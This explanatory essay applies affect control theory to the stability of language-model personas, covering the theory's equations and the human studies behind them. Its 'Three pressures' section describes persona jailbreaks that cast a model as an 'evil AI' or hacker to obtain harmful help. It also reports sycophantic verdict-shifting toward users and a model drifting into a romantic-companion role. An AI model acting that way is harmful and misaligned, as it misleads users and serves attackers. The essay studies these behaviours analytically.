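# Affect control theory and the stability of language model personas

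## Chat personas and affect control theory in outline

Affect control theory is a sociological theory of how people behave towards one another. The American social psychologist David Heise developed it in the 1970s. It holds that people attach stable feelings to social roles such as judge, mother or employee, and act so that events keep confirming those feelings. Chat models such as Claude and ChatGPT also speak in roles. They speak as a helpful assistant by default, and as a pirate, a tutor or a judge on request. When users challenge these roles, the model sometimes stays in character and sometimes doesn't. It is an open question whether Heise's theory describes this behaviour. Researchers have tested single parts of the theory on language models, but nobody appears to have published a study that fits the whole theory to a chat model's own replies.

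In a hypothetical case, a law school uses a chat model for practice hearings and instructs it to be a stern judge, formal and sparing with praise. Halfway through a hearing, a student who has just lost a motion tells the model that it is the sweetest judge anyone could ask for, more like a favourite aunt. If the model behaves as Heise thought people do, what would it write next?

The judge could thank the student warmly and go easier on the next motion, or it could ignore the compliment. But the compliment has made the judge seem softer and friendlier than a stern judge should, so the theory first suggests a reply that makes it seem stern again. It might make a dry remark about flattery, then ask a harder question than the student would otherwise have faced. *Affect Control Theory*, a handbook chapter by Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup, describes a similar human case. A novice whom an expert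 compliments may feel elated but still act to bring the expert's opinion back down to a level that suits a novice.

### How a chat model comes to have a persona

A persona is the character a chat model speaks as. It originates in pretraining, when developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. All kinds of people wrote that text or appear in it, so predicting how it continues means predicting what each of them would say. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants.

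A model that has only been pretrained can act as an assistant if its input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Researchers did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training makes the character much more dependable. Developers train the model on many such dialogues so that the assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and thoughtful. The result is the default Assistant, the persona a chat model shows when nobody has assigned it another.

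Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think post-training mostly selects and refines one character out of the many a model can already play. They are unsure how complete that account is. One view they discuss is that the model is a neutral engine that simulates the Assistant. Another is that the model has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. The difference matters when applying a theory of human roles to a model, because a theory about the character would miss whatever the model does for reasons outside the character.

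Prompts assign other personas. The usual place is the system prompt, a set of instructions that an operator puts ahead of the conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this on a large scale. They drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and leviathan, with five system prompts for each, and put the same 240 questions to three models in every role. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A further model then judged whether each reply fully took on the role, took on some of it while still admitting to being an AI, or did not take it on at all. (The three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, are small and old by the standards of late 2026.)

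The model typically only half adopted roles close to the Assistant's work, such as lawyer or researcher. It would offer legal advice while also saying that it was a language model. A chat model playing a judge may well do the same, which makes the practice hearing harder to interpret. If the reply to the compliment turns warm, the judge may have softened, or the default Assistant's friendliness may have shown through.

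Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default Assistant persona. During some conversations, the models' internal activity and behaviour moved away from this persona, which researchers call drift.

### The theory in words

Heise wanted a formal account of social behaviour that would cover both what people routinely do in their roles and what they do when something odd happens. He built it from three existing lines of work. The psychologist Charles Osgood had found a way to measure the feelings that words carry. Harry Gollob had studied how the words in a sentence combine to form an impression of a person. William Powers had described perception and behaviour as a control system.

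In the 1950s, Osgood and his colleagues found that people's reactions to very different things vary mainly along three scales: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (quiet to lively), together abbreviated EPA. Each scale combines several related judgments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation*, something useful also tends to seem good and pleasant, a powerful person tends to seem large and deep, and a young person often seems fast, noisy and bright. Raters mark a position on a line between opposed adjectives, where zero is neutral and further steps are labeled "slightly", "quite", "extremely" and "infinitely", with "infinitely" scored as 4.3. Osgood's group found the same three scales in more than twenty-five nations.

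The three numbers in an EPA profile leave out a good deal about an identity. Robinson and colleagues point out that a winner and a hero have similar ratings, although one beats rivals and the other rescues people. Similarly, a profile could show how forceful and cold the practice judge is, but not whether the judge knows the rules of evidence.

A sentiment is the stable rating of a role or an act, outside any particular event. Middle-class Americans broadly agree that a father is good, powerful and fairly lively, whatever they think of their own fathers. Sentiments differ between cultures. American and Canadian students rate authorities such as employers positively, while German students rate authorities negatively. A chat model is trained on text from many cultures, so anyone who applies the theory to one has to decide which culture's ratings to use.

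Events temporarily change these ratings. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, a boss browbeats an employee at an office party. An onlooker then feels differently about this boss, this employee and even this party, but the onlooker's view of bosses in general doesn't change. The temporary rating is called an impression. Deflection is the mismatch between impressions and sentiments, summed over the people and the act. A parent helping a child causes little deflection and seems normal, while a parent harming a child causes a great deal.

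The control principle is Heise's claim that people act, and interpret what others do, to keep deflection low. *Social action as the control of affect* (Heise, 1977), the article that set out the theory, described sentiments as the reference signals of a control system. A household thermostat is one such system. It has a set temperature (the reference), senses the temperature of the room (the perception), compares the two (the mismatch), and switches the heating on or off (the correction). In the practice hearing, the sentiment for a stern judge is the reference, the impression that the compliment leaves is the perception, and the judge's next remark is the correction.

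In Heise's model, the correction depends on what went wrong. Robinson and colleagues give the example of an employee who corrects a boss. Ordinarily, the acts that best suit an employee facing a boss include agreeing, obeying and speaking to. After the employee has corrected the boss, the best next act is closer to admiring, which is slightly nicer and more deferential than usual. This counts as compensation, meaning an act that corrects for the preceding disturbance by going beyond a return to normal.

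A chat model that stays stern after the compliment has kept its persona, but the instructions still in its context may be enough to explain that. A reply would suggest something like Heise's loop only if it changed because of the compliment and in the direction that offsets it.

People can reduce deflection by reinterpreting the event as well as by acting. A man who walks away from someone may be departing, escaping or deserting, and according to the theory observers choose the reading that best fits who they take the two people to be. The judge could likewise read the compliment as an attempt to curry favour, which reflects mainly on the student.

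For some events, neither remedy is enough. When a nurse abandons a patient, no later act by the nurse would, according to the model, fully restore the picture of a responsible professional. Observers may then stop seeing the person as a proper nurse and see them as something like a "malcontent" instead. This relabelling lowers deflection by changing the identity observers assign to the person. In *Affect Control Theory*, a short statement on the theory's website, Heise (1997) wrote that people who cannot maintain appropriate feelings through action "change their views of the situation". In the terms of the 1977 article, this is a higher order of control because it changes the reference itself.

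Affect control theory can account for the warm reply to the student as relabelling. Robinson and colleagues remark that "kind" may alter the meaning of "judge" considerably, since people do not especially expect judges to be kind. If the model accepts the compliment and becomes a kind judge, the theory predicts that it will stay kind and try to restore that kindness after a later insult. A model that softens for one reply and then reverts has not taken on the new identity. Telling these outcomes apart takes several turns of conversation.

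Peter Burke's identity control theory uses much the same loop, but Stets and Serpe explain in *Identity Theory* that people in Burke's version maintain the meaning of their own identity, while people in Heise's maintain the meaning of the whole situation, including other people's identities and the acts between them. Burke also holds that excessive praise feels bad, while Heise holds that it feels good, although both expect the person to correct for it.

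### Three pressures on a persona

Role pressure occurs when the other party treats a persona as if it had a different identity or rank. For example, a student applies role pressure by addressing a judge as a favourite aunt, even without telling the model to stop being a judge. Few published examples show role pressure on its own. The closest is in Anthropic's summary of the work by Lu and colleagues, which describes a long conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually came to present itself as the romantic companion of a simulated user in emotional distress. The user's distress may have contributed as much to this change as any implied role, so the case is at best suggestive.

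People do not always resist role pressure either. Stets and Serpe describe a study of inmates at a Californian correctional facility. To the researchers' surprise, the inmates at first adopted other people's view of them as criminals and did little to counter it, perhaps because they lacked the power to resist. A chat model is in a similarly weak position because it has been trained to go along with what users ask.

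In a persona jailbreak, the user instructs the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests, such as an "evil AI" or a "darkweb hacker", and then makes such a request. According to affect control theory, people who hold a bad identity confirm it by behaving badly. By the same reasoning, a model that has accepted the role of a criminal hacker would keep deflection low by helping with the crime. The model would still be acting to confirm its identity, but the attacker would have changed which identity it confirms. This explanation is an inference from the theory, and a successful jailbreak does not by itself support it, because the model could simply be following the instruction.

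Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or giving way to a user against the evidence or against the model's own earlier answer. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* lists "sucking up to users" among the personality changes that models undergo. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models judged conduct described in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model judged the conduct both independently and in a reply to the user. Some verdicts that went against the user in the independent judgment shifted in the user's favour in the reply, and this happened more often when the context included the user's emotional state.

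A model can adopt a gentler tone without changing its verdict. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that seven of nine models used more validating language when they personalised their replies to moral dilemmas, but only three of the nine became more likely to accept the user's framing. EPA ratings are better suited to measuring the tone than the verdict.

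A model playing a stern judge loses the persona if it gives in to flattery, but a sycophantic reply from the default Assistant might be consistent with its persona. If the sentiment attached to the Assistant is similar to that of an employee facing a boss, then agreeing and obeying are close to the acts that best confirm it. Whether this is so depends on how the Assistant and the user are rated, so a researcher has to measure those ratings before calling any given reply a failure of control.

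None of this requires a chat model to feel anything. "Affect" in Heise's theory means the associations that words and events carry on the three scales, and Robinson and colleagues distinguish it from emotion. They say that deflection, not emotion, triggers the corrective act, which is why the elated novice can still work against the compliment. Marks and colleagues similarly find it reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and preferences, as one would those of a character in a story, but leave open whether AI systems have conscious experiences. People can rate the text of the practice judge's answer to the student for warmth, strength and liveliness without settling what, if anything, the model feels.

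## How deflection is calculated and reduced

Researchers can quantify each step of Heise's control loop. A recurring example in the literature is a professor who yells at a student.

### An event as nine numbers

The theory reduces an event to an actor, a behaviour and an object (the person acted on). Each is rated for evaluation, potency and activity, which gives nine numbers. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017) takes its ratings from a survey carried out in Indiana between 2002 and 2004. A professor is rated (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) and a student (1.8, 0.7, 1.2), so the two seem about equally nice, but the professor seems more powerful and the student livelier.

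The behaviour needs a profile too. Mostafavi and Porter (2021), in *How emoji and word embedding helps to unveil emotional transitions*, give "shout at someone" as (−1.08, 0.85, 1.89), which is mildly bad, fairly strong and very lively. Written in the order actor, behaviour, object, the sentiments for the event are:

f = (1.7, 1.8, 0.5, −1.08, 0.85, 1.89, 1.8, 0.7, 1.2)

### From sentiments to impressions

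The impressions, τ, are nine numbers in the same order. Each has its own equation, and researchers write all nine together as

τ = M·G(f)

G(f) is a list of the number 1, the sentiments, and certain products of the sentiments, such as the actor's evaluation times the behaviour's evaluation. M is a table of coefficients with one row for each impression and one column for each item in the list. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) uses a list of 29 items, so its M has 9 rows and 29 columns.

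The coefficients come from human ratings. Heise's *Empirically Investigating Determinants of Normative Processes* describes the largest study, which Lynn Smith-Lovin published in 1987. Undergraduates in North Carolina rated actors, behaviours and objects in isolation, then again within 515 short descriptions of events, such as an athlete entertaining a teammate. Smith-Lovin tried to cover all 512 kinds of event that are possible when each of nine ratings can be positive or negative. Statistical analysis then shows which sentiments, and which products of sentiments, predict the second set of ratings. The coverage of events was uneven. Only eight percent of the verbs had negative potency, and none was more than slightly weak, so the equations rest on little evidence about feeble acts.

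The equation for how good the actor seems after the event is:

A′e = −0.26 + 0.41Ae + 0.42Be − 0.02Bp − 0.10Ba + 0.03Oe + 0.06Op + 0.05AeBe + 0.03AeOp + 0.12BeOe − 0.05BeOp − 0.05BpOe + 0.03AeBeOe − 0.02AeBeOp

A, B and O stand for actor, behaviour and object, and the small letters for evaluation, potency and activity. Mostafavi and Porter print this equation in full but label it as the one for the actor's activity. That must be a mistake, because Heise's *Interact Guide* (2013) gives the same opening coefficients for the actor's evaluation. Interact is the program that runs these calculations, and this equation is its version for American men. *Equations*, the documentation of a software package that collects such coefficients, lists other sets estimated for Canada, Germany, Japan, China, Egypt and Morocco, and a newer American set from 2010.

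How good a person seems after an act depends mostly on the person's usual goodness, which has a weight of 0.41, and the goodness of the act, which has a weight of 0.42.

The products capture how the parts of an event fit together. The largest, 0.12BeOe, raises the actor's standing when the act suits its target, as with kindness to a good person or harshness to a bad one, and lowers it when the two clash. When Heise set this term to zero in all nine equations and reran an exchange between a conscientious employee and a generous employer, the evaluation of the employee's best next act dropped from 1.62 to 1.46. The term's effect is about half as strong in Germany as in the United States, and one of Heise's analyses found none among Canadians, although the *Interact Guide* lists it as present in every culture studied.

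The term −0.05BeOp adjusts for the recipient's power. People get slightly less credit for being nice to a powerful person, which Heise connects with sycophancy, and slightly more for being nice to a weak person, which counts as mercy. Harsh behavior looks braver when its target is strong and more ruthless when its target is weak. Under the term 0.05AeBe, good people get some extra credit for behaving well and are judged more harshly for behaving badly.

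For the professor, the constant and the single ratings add up to −0.127 and the products add −0.402, for a total of −0.528. A professor who normally rates 1.7 on evaluation now seems slightly bad. The biggest contribution among the products, −0.233, comes from BeOe, because the target of the yelling is nice.

The other eight equations work the same way. According to Hoey and colleagues, most observers would also find this professor a bit less powerful than usual and certainly more active.

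### Measuring the mismatch

Deflection adds up the squared differences between sentiments and impressions:

D = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − τᵢ)²

The weights w allow some ratings to count more than others, but researchers usually set them all to 1. The professor's evaluation has moved by 1.7 − (−0.528) = 2.228, and the square of that is 4.96. This is one of nine squared terms, and none of them can be negative, so D for the whole event is at least 4.96.

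Heise's guide includes an event with all nine impressions, in which an army officer supervises an enlistee:

| Element | Sentiment (E, P, A) | Impression (E, P, A) | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 0.72, 1.87, 1.41 | 0.75, 1.59, 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Supervising | 1.30, 1.30, 1.14 | 0.76, 1.21, 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Enlistee | 1.39, 0.88, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.32, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The shares add up to 1.09, and Interact gives 1.08 because it uses unrounded figures. More than half of this small deflection comes from the enlistee, because being supervised makes the enlistee seem weaker and less good. In Robinson and colleagues' examples, an employee correcting a boss produces a deflection of 2.0, and a nurse abandoning a patient produces 19.0. Yelling at a student therefore produces much more deflection than routine friction at work, although these figures come from different editions of the ratings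 and equations and are only roughly comparable.

The standard measure of deflection is this squared quantity, but some papers, including Mostafavi and Porter's, describe deflection as a Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum. *Friend or Foe* (Joseph and Morgan, 2021) calls it an "unnormalized Euclidean distance" but prints the squared formula, and *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments* (Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson, 2022) uses both descriptions. Taking the root would not change which act is best, because the act that minimizes D also minimizes its root, but it would change comparisons between events. The nurse's deflection is more than nine times the employee's on the squared measure, but only about three times after taking the root.

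### Finding the next act

For a second event, G uses the latest impressions of the two people and the sentiment for the new behaviour. D still compares the outcome with the original sentiments. In the example, the professor's evaluation starts at −0.528 in the next calculation, while the target remains 1.7.

The unknown is now the new behaviour, whose three ratings can be written as b. No term in the equations multiplies one behaviour rating by another, so, as Hoey and colleagues show, the impressions are linear in the behaviour:

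τ = Hb + c

Here H and c are coefficients that depend on the current impressions of the two people. Substituting this into the formula for D gives a quadratic expression in three unknowns. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, and the best act is at the bottom, where the slope of D is zero in all three directions. Setting the three slopes to zero gives three linear equations. Their solution is a profile of three numbers, and Interact lists the behaviours in its dictionary with the closest ratings.

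A smaller version of the problem fits on paper. Take only the equation for the actor's evaluation, leave the student at the usual ratings, and suppose that the professor's next act has the potency and activity of "suggest", which Hoey and colleagues rate at (1.8, 1.4, 0.8). Had the professor not yelled, the equation would reduce to

A′e = 0.335 + 0.754Be

To come out at 1.7, the professor needs an act with an evaluation of about 1.8. An ordinary suggestion fits almost perfectly. After the yelling, the equation becomes

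A′e = −0.626 + 0.553Be

The same suggestion now brings the professor up to only 0.37. Getting back to 1.7 in a single step would take an act rated about 4.2, which is close to the scale's maximum of 4.3 and nicer than almost anything people do. The professor starts lower, and each unit of niceness also raises the professor's rating less, because kindness has a smaller effect in the equation when the person being kind currently seems bad.

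The full calculation would give a less extreme result because it also has to balance keeping the professor suitably powerful, restoring the student, and preserving the meaning of the act.

This dependence on the last event distinguishes control from habit. A professor acting from habit would make the same ordinary suggestion whatever had happened before, but one who was controlling impressions would offer something warmer after yelling and return to ordinary suggestions once the damage was repaired.

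Habit alone can still reduce deflection. If the professor keeps making ordinary suggestions after the outburst, the simplified equation gives evaluations of 0.37, 0.90 and 1.22 after the first three, and they continue to climb towards the usual level. Recovery alone therefore doesn't show that the professor was correcting for the outburst. To show control, the professor's acts after the outburst would have to differ from those on a normal day. The same applies to a chat model that drifts out of its persona and then returns.

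The ideal act can change only slightly after an event that causes deflection. Robinson and colleagues give the full solution for an employee who has corrected a boss. Before the correction, the employee's ideal act toward the boss has an evaluation, potency and activity profile of (1.84, 0.03, 0.74). Afterwards the profile is (1.96, −0.37, 0.86), and the main change is a drop of 0.40 in potency. The boss could make the repair instead by instructing, reassuring or counselling the employee, which are all acts with profiles close to (1.46, 1.34, −0.49).

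Lowering deflection can also mean being unpleasant. When Heise first got the program to run properly, in 1972, the test case was two enemies, Mac and Bob. Bob insulted Mac, and the program had to find Mac's response, which was to hit Bob. The dictionary offered few choices at the time, but the result makes sense because a hostile act is in character for an enemy.

### Changing the reading of the event

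The researcher can use the same equations to model reinterpretation, by changing the behaviour while keeping the people fixed, or relabelling, by changing one person's label while keeping the behaviour fixed.

Suppose an onlooker decides that the professor was giving an order rather than yelling. Hoey and colleagues rate "command" at (−0.1, 1.3, 1.6). The professor's evaluation after the event is then 0.19 instead of −0.53. The professor still seems less nice than usual, but the evaluation's contribution to D falls by more than half, from 4.96 to 2.28.

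A more generous reading of the event can reduce deflection more. The nurse who abandoned a patient might explain that the patient wanted to be left alone. The act then looks like accommodating the patient, with a profile near (2.02, 1.06, −0.17), which suits a nurse. Mostafavi and Porter, citing earlier research, note that people who redefine an event most often change their view of the behaviour rather than the identities.

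Relabelling treats the identity as the unknown. In the professor's case, the evaluation equation is solved for a person who would seem no better and no worse after shouting at a student. That person has an evaluation of about −1.6, which is closer to a bully's than to a professor's, and an observer who adopts this label no longer finds the yelling out of character. The full solution for the nurse is (−2.34, 0.00, −0.69), the profile for the label "malcontent".

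Observers can also relabel the victim. If they keep the labels "nurse" and "abandon", the patient would need the profile (−1.59, 1.96, 5.85). No identity fits because the last number is off the scale, but the nearest are outlaw, gangster and mobster. Robinson and colleagues link this calculation to the tendency to blame victims.

Joseph and Morgan point out that the theory has no measure of which roles belong together, so a label could match a profile's numbers and still be absurd in the setting. Researchers avoid this by first limiting the choice to labels that fit the setting, such as principals, teachers, staff and students for an event in a school.

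A milder form of relabelling keeps the role and adds a trait. An observer may come to see an employee who corrects a boss as a "contemptuous employee". Separate equations combine the trait with the role. In the set that Mostafavi and colleagues print, the trait's evaluation is weighted 0.62 and the role's 0.50, so the goodness of "kind" counts for more than the goodness of "judge" in the combined evaluation of a "kind judge".

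Interact can also change a sentiment gradually. Heise added this option in 2005 for cases in which people stop making events fit their sentiments and let the events shape the sentiments instead. After each event, the program calculates which identity would have suited each participant's part in it. It averages these identities over a chosen number of recent events and uses the average as the new reference. A series of mildly unusual events can therefore move an identity a long way, even if no single event is unusual enough to force a new label. Heise applied the method to Egypt and Israel in the 1970s, when their relations were changing.

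### What emotion signals

Deflection is a single number that measures how badly an event fits, but not in which direction. An undeserved compliment and an undeserved insult might produce the same D. In the theory, emotion indicates the direction, because it has its own evaluation, potency and activity.

*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) defines emotion as the difference between sentiment and impression on the three scales. Robinson and colleagues use fitted equations that also take account of the impression itself. For pleasantness, these come roughly to

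emotion = τ + (τ − f)

People feel good when an event makes them look good, and even better when it makes them look better than their role suggests. For potency and activity, the impression itself counts for about half as much. By this approximation, the professor's emotion after yelling has an evaluation of −0.53 − 2.23 = −2.76, which is very unpleasant. When an event confirms an identity exactly, the impression doesn't differ from the role, and the person feels the emotion characteristic of that role. For a minister, the theory predicts feeling generous, compassionate and kind.

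Emotions also inform other people. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* describes emotions as signals of how well an event fits and how to repair it. If the student looks hurt, the professor can tell that the yelling has damaged their relationship, and may make up with the student.

An emotion normally passes with the event that caused it. If it lasts, it becomes a mood, and the theory treats it as part of the person's identity. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a father whose child comes home two hours after curfew. While he is an "angry father", his reference values are less nice, more powerful and livelier than a father's usual values, and the acts that keep deflection low also keep him angry.

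## How well the theory predicts people

Affect control theory predicts that people with an unflattering identity, like the angry father, will act in ways that preserve it. This is the theory's most distinctive prediction, because many psychologists assume that everyone wants others to think well of them. It follows from the formula for deflection, in which an impression two points too good counts as much as one two points too bad.

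Suppose one person has a self-view of +1 on evaluation and another has a self-view of −1, and that a stranger's verdict leaves an impression of either +1 or −1. The rough equation for pleasantness, τ + (τ − f), and the evaluation term of deflection then give:

| Self-view (f) | Impression after the verdict (τ) | Pleasantness | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −3 | 4 |
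| −1 | +1 | +3 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A person with a poor self-view feels much better after praise, but keeps deflection low by staying with someone who criticizes them. For a person with a good self-view, praise is both pleasant and confirming. An experiment can therefore separate the desire to feel good from the desire to have one's self-view confirmed only if it includes people who think poorly of themselves.

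### Choosing a critic

Robinson and Smith-Lovin (1992), in *Selective interaction as a strategy for identity maintenance*, recruited psychology students with either very high or fairly low social self-esteem. The researchers adapted their method from William Swann, a psychologist whose self-verification theory also holds that people seek out those who see them as they see themselves. As Robinson and colleagues describe it, each student read a three-minute passage from *Jonathan Livingston Seagull*, believing that two raters were judging the performance. The students received the raters' verdicts, reported how they felt after the first one, and chose a rater to interact with in the next part of the experiment.

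Praise made both groups feel good and criticism made both feel bad. But the students tended to choose the rater who agreed with their view of themselves, even when that rater had made them feel worse.

The samples were small, with 75 participants for the results on feelings and 78 for the choice of rater, according to *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010), a statistical review of such experiments. The review gives two correlations for each result. Enhancement is the effect of praise on people in general, and verification is how much their responses depend on whether the verdict matches their self-view. For negative feelings, enhancement was 0.35 and verification was zero. For the choice of rater, enhancement was 0.38 and verification was 0.50.

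Praise also attracted the students. For those with low social self-esteem, the effect that favored the critic (0.50) was not much larger than the opposing effect of praise (0.38), so they probably preferred the critic much less strongly than the other students preferred the admirer.

The identity being tested was also only mildly bad. Robinson and colleagues note that many items on the self-esteem scale concerned public speaking and self-presentation, and that scores did not correlate with general self-esteem or depression. The experiment can't show that the same preference holds for people with much worse identities, such as those who see themselves as criminals.

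### Praise against confirmation

Some psychologists argue that the desire for praise normally overrides the desire for confirmation. If they are right, the theory's account of bad identities fails for most people most of the time. Kwang and Swann tested the argument by pooling studies that had measured participants' self-views as well as their responses to feedback:

| Response | Enhancement | Verification |
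|---|---|---|
| Judging feedback, for example its accuracy or causes | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings about feedback | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Seeking feedback or choosing evaluators | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality where the risk of rejection is high | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality where the risk of rejection is low | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The first three rows fit Heise's separation of emotion from action reasonably well. Praise affects feelings more, while self-views affect beliefs more. But the result for seeking feedback is close to a tie. Verification was ahead when people had to choose which feedback to see (0.32 against 0.18), but enhancement was ahead when they only rated how much they wanted to read it (0.41 against 0.27). Swann is also reviewing the evidence for his own theory.

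Kwang and Swann reply to advocates of self-enhancement that many of the studies cited in its favour never measured self-views. About 70 percent of people in an ordinary sample think well of themselves, so when most of a sample prefers praise, many may be choosing the feedback that confirms what they already believe about themselves.

The same person can also want both praise and confirmation of their flaws. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, found that people with low self-esteem preferred to hear about their good points but sought unfavourable feedback when it concerned their bad points.

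Fear of rejection can also affect whom people choose. Rudich and Vallacher (1999), in *To belong or to self-enhance?*, predicted that people with low self-esteem would choose whoever showed interest in a relationship, regardless of that person's opinion of them. In one of their studies, with 50 participants, the critic also seemed likely to reject the participant. Kwang and Swann put the enhancement effect there at 0.60 and the verification effect at −0.62, a complete reversal. They left the study out of their averages because it mixed criticism with rejection, but treat the result as important. The formula for deflection has no term for the risk of losing a relationship, so affect control theory needs some additional motive to explain this result.

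Researchers also dispute why people prefer feedback that confirms their self-views. *Says Who?*, which reports two preregistered studies with 342 adults, argues that people prefer such feedback because they find it more accurate. The studies varied whether the feedback came from a student or an experienced psychologist. The same explanation could cover the 1992 experiment, where self-views affected how accurate the students thought the feedback was, with a verification effect of 0.41. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, is more sceptical and calls the evidence for self-verification "weak and circumstantial". A person who turns down an undeserved compliment may want to keep an identity intact or may just think the compliment is wrong. The same ambiguity would arise if a chat model turned one down.

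Self-reports may also miss some of people's reactions to feedback. In two experiments by Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues, interviewers gave participants positive or negative feedback during a speech task. Participants reported less negative feeling after praise than after criticism, whatever their self-view, but their physiological reactions and facial expressions after criticism depended on their self-view.

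People with good self-views can also receive too much praise, which is closer to the stern judge's situation. Kwang and Swann describe a study in which people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who judged them either negatively or extremely positively. The evidence on how excessive praise feels is mixed. Robinson and colleagues report one line of work in which people felt better when they received more reward than they had earned, as Heise's theory predicts. They also report a survey of newly married couples in which people felt worse when their spouses rated them above their own self-image, as Burke's theory predicts.

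A chat model doesn't choose its users, so the closest human behaviour for comparison is how people reply to someone who has misjudged them. Kwang and Swann found only one study of this that met their criteria. It measured how much 24 participants questioned or disputed the feedback they received, and found a verification effect of 0.47 and an enhancement effect of zero. This supports the theory, but 24 people are a small sample on which to base a human standard.

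### Imagined events and real groups

Other researchers have tested the theory's predictions about emotion over a wider range of events. Robinson and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Heise and Cassandra Calhan in which students imagined themselves in 128 situations, such as flattering a professor or being condemned by an evangelist. The students marked on a chart of emotions what they would feel. Their answers were usually close to the emotion the equations predicted and rarely far from it.

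Asking students to imagine events makes it easy to cover many roles, but the students could give the expected answers because they know which feelings people associate with which situations. A language model could do well on the same test by drawing on what people have written about emotions, without acting to restore any identity.

Smith-Lovin and William Douglass applied the theory to two congregations, one Unitarian and one belonging to the Metropolitan Community Church, a denomination that serves gay people. Members of each rated thirty identities and thirty behaviours. The two groups largely agreed about the behaviours but differed sharply about religious and gay identities. The Interact program used these ratings to predict a livelier and more forceful style of worship in the Metropolitan church. The predicted behaviour of a minister towards a worshipper had a profile of (0.9, 1.7,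 0.7) there, compared with (0.3, 1.0, 0.2) among the Unitarians.

To check the predictions, the researchers wrote sixty descriptions of events involving gay and religious people. They used the Metropolitan church's ratings to choose the behaviour in twenty events and the Unitarians' ratings for another twenty, and drew the behaviour at random for the rest. Seven members of the Metropolitan church judged the events based on their own congregation's ratings more likely than those based on the Unitarians'. This suggests that predictions improve when the ratings come from the right group, but the study used only seven judges, and they rated how plausible the events seemed, not how often such events happened.

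Francis (1997), in *Ideology and Interpersonal Emotion Management*, provides some evidence about relabelling from observation of two support groups, one for divorced people and one for bereaved people. According to Robinson and colleagues, the divorced members saw themselves as failures at marriage, and the bereaved members felt responsible for their partners' pain and death. The leaders could not undo the divorce or the death. They encouraged members to see themselves as good, strong people and to place the responsibility on the former partner, rather than working directly on the members' bad feelings. They then encouraged forgiveness, which suits a good person and so helps support the new identity.

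Francis found this "unexpectedly congruent" with affect control theory. If the fit was a surprise, Francis could not have chosen the groups to suit the theory. A qualitative study can't show whether the members' identities moved by the amounts the equations predict, but this one does show people taking on an identity that others have offered them, which the 1992 experiment did not examine.

Mostafavi and colleagues count more than a hundred published validations and applications of the theory, but they cite only three experiments on social behaviour and performance, including the one from 1992. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that research has focused almost entirely on evaluation rather than potency or activity. The human evidence is therefore weakest for comparisons with a persona such as the stern judge, whose authority matters at least as much as its niceness.

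### How people see machines

*Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shank, Hammond and Sajjad, 2025) tested whether equations estimated from events between people also work when a machine takes part. 151 American adults rated familiar technologies on the three scales. The researchers then paired each technology with the human identity whose ratings were closest, such as a spam bot with a womanizer and Google Assistant with a lecturer.

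In Study 1, another 405 adults read sentences in which a technology or its human counterpart helped, failed, pleased or disappointed a person, then rated the actor. The analysis covered 55 pairs and four behaviours, giving 220 average impressions of humans and 220 of technologies. Shank and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within one point of the average rating on a scale from −4 to 4.

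Study 2 compared technologies that act and technologies that people act on. Study 2a had 241 participants and used eight conversational technologies, including Siri and a generic "chatbot", with behaviours such as deceiving, obeying and listening to. Study 2b had 236 participants and used eight moving technologies, including drones and self-driving cars, with behaviours such as hitting, avoiding and watching.

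| Impression predicted | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human acting (Study 1) | 86.4% | 60.9% | 87.3% |
| Technology acting (Study 1) | 66.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| Conversational technology acting (2a) | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| Conversational technology acted upon (2a) | 64.2% | 95.0% | 56.7% |
| Moving technology acting (2b) | 81.3% | 88.5% | 72.9% |
| Moving technology acted upon (2b) | 58.3% | 71.9% | 52.1% |

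In Study 1, the equations predicted evaluation and activity less accurately for technologies than for people. The smaller gap on potency was not statistically significant. Even for people, the equations missed potency by more than a point in about four cases out of ten, so a chat model that fits poorly on potency may fit no worse than people do.

The percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. In Study 1, a cutoff of two points raises accuracy above 90 percent for technologies and above 95 percent for humans, while a cutoff of half a point lowers it to about 35 and 45 percent, respectively. Shank and colleagues chose one point because it is the distance between neighbouring labels such as "slightly" and "quite", but they call the choice arbitrary. One point is a generous margin when deflection is small. Errors of one point on three ratings could add 3.0 to deflection, while an employee correcting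 a boss produces only 2.0 in total.

It is also hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the equations, because the paper does not compare them with a simpler rule, such as predicting that the event changes nothing. Such a rule might do well in some conditions. Shank and colleagues suggest that the 95 percent figure may reflect how little a conversational act usually changes the power of the technology that receives it.

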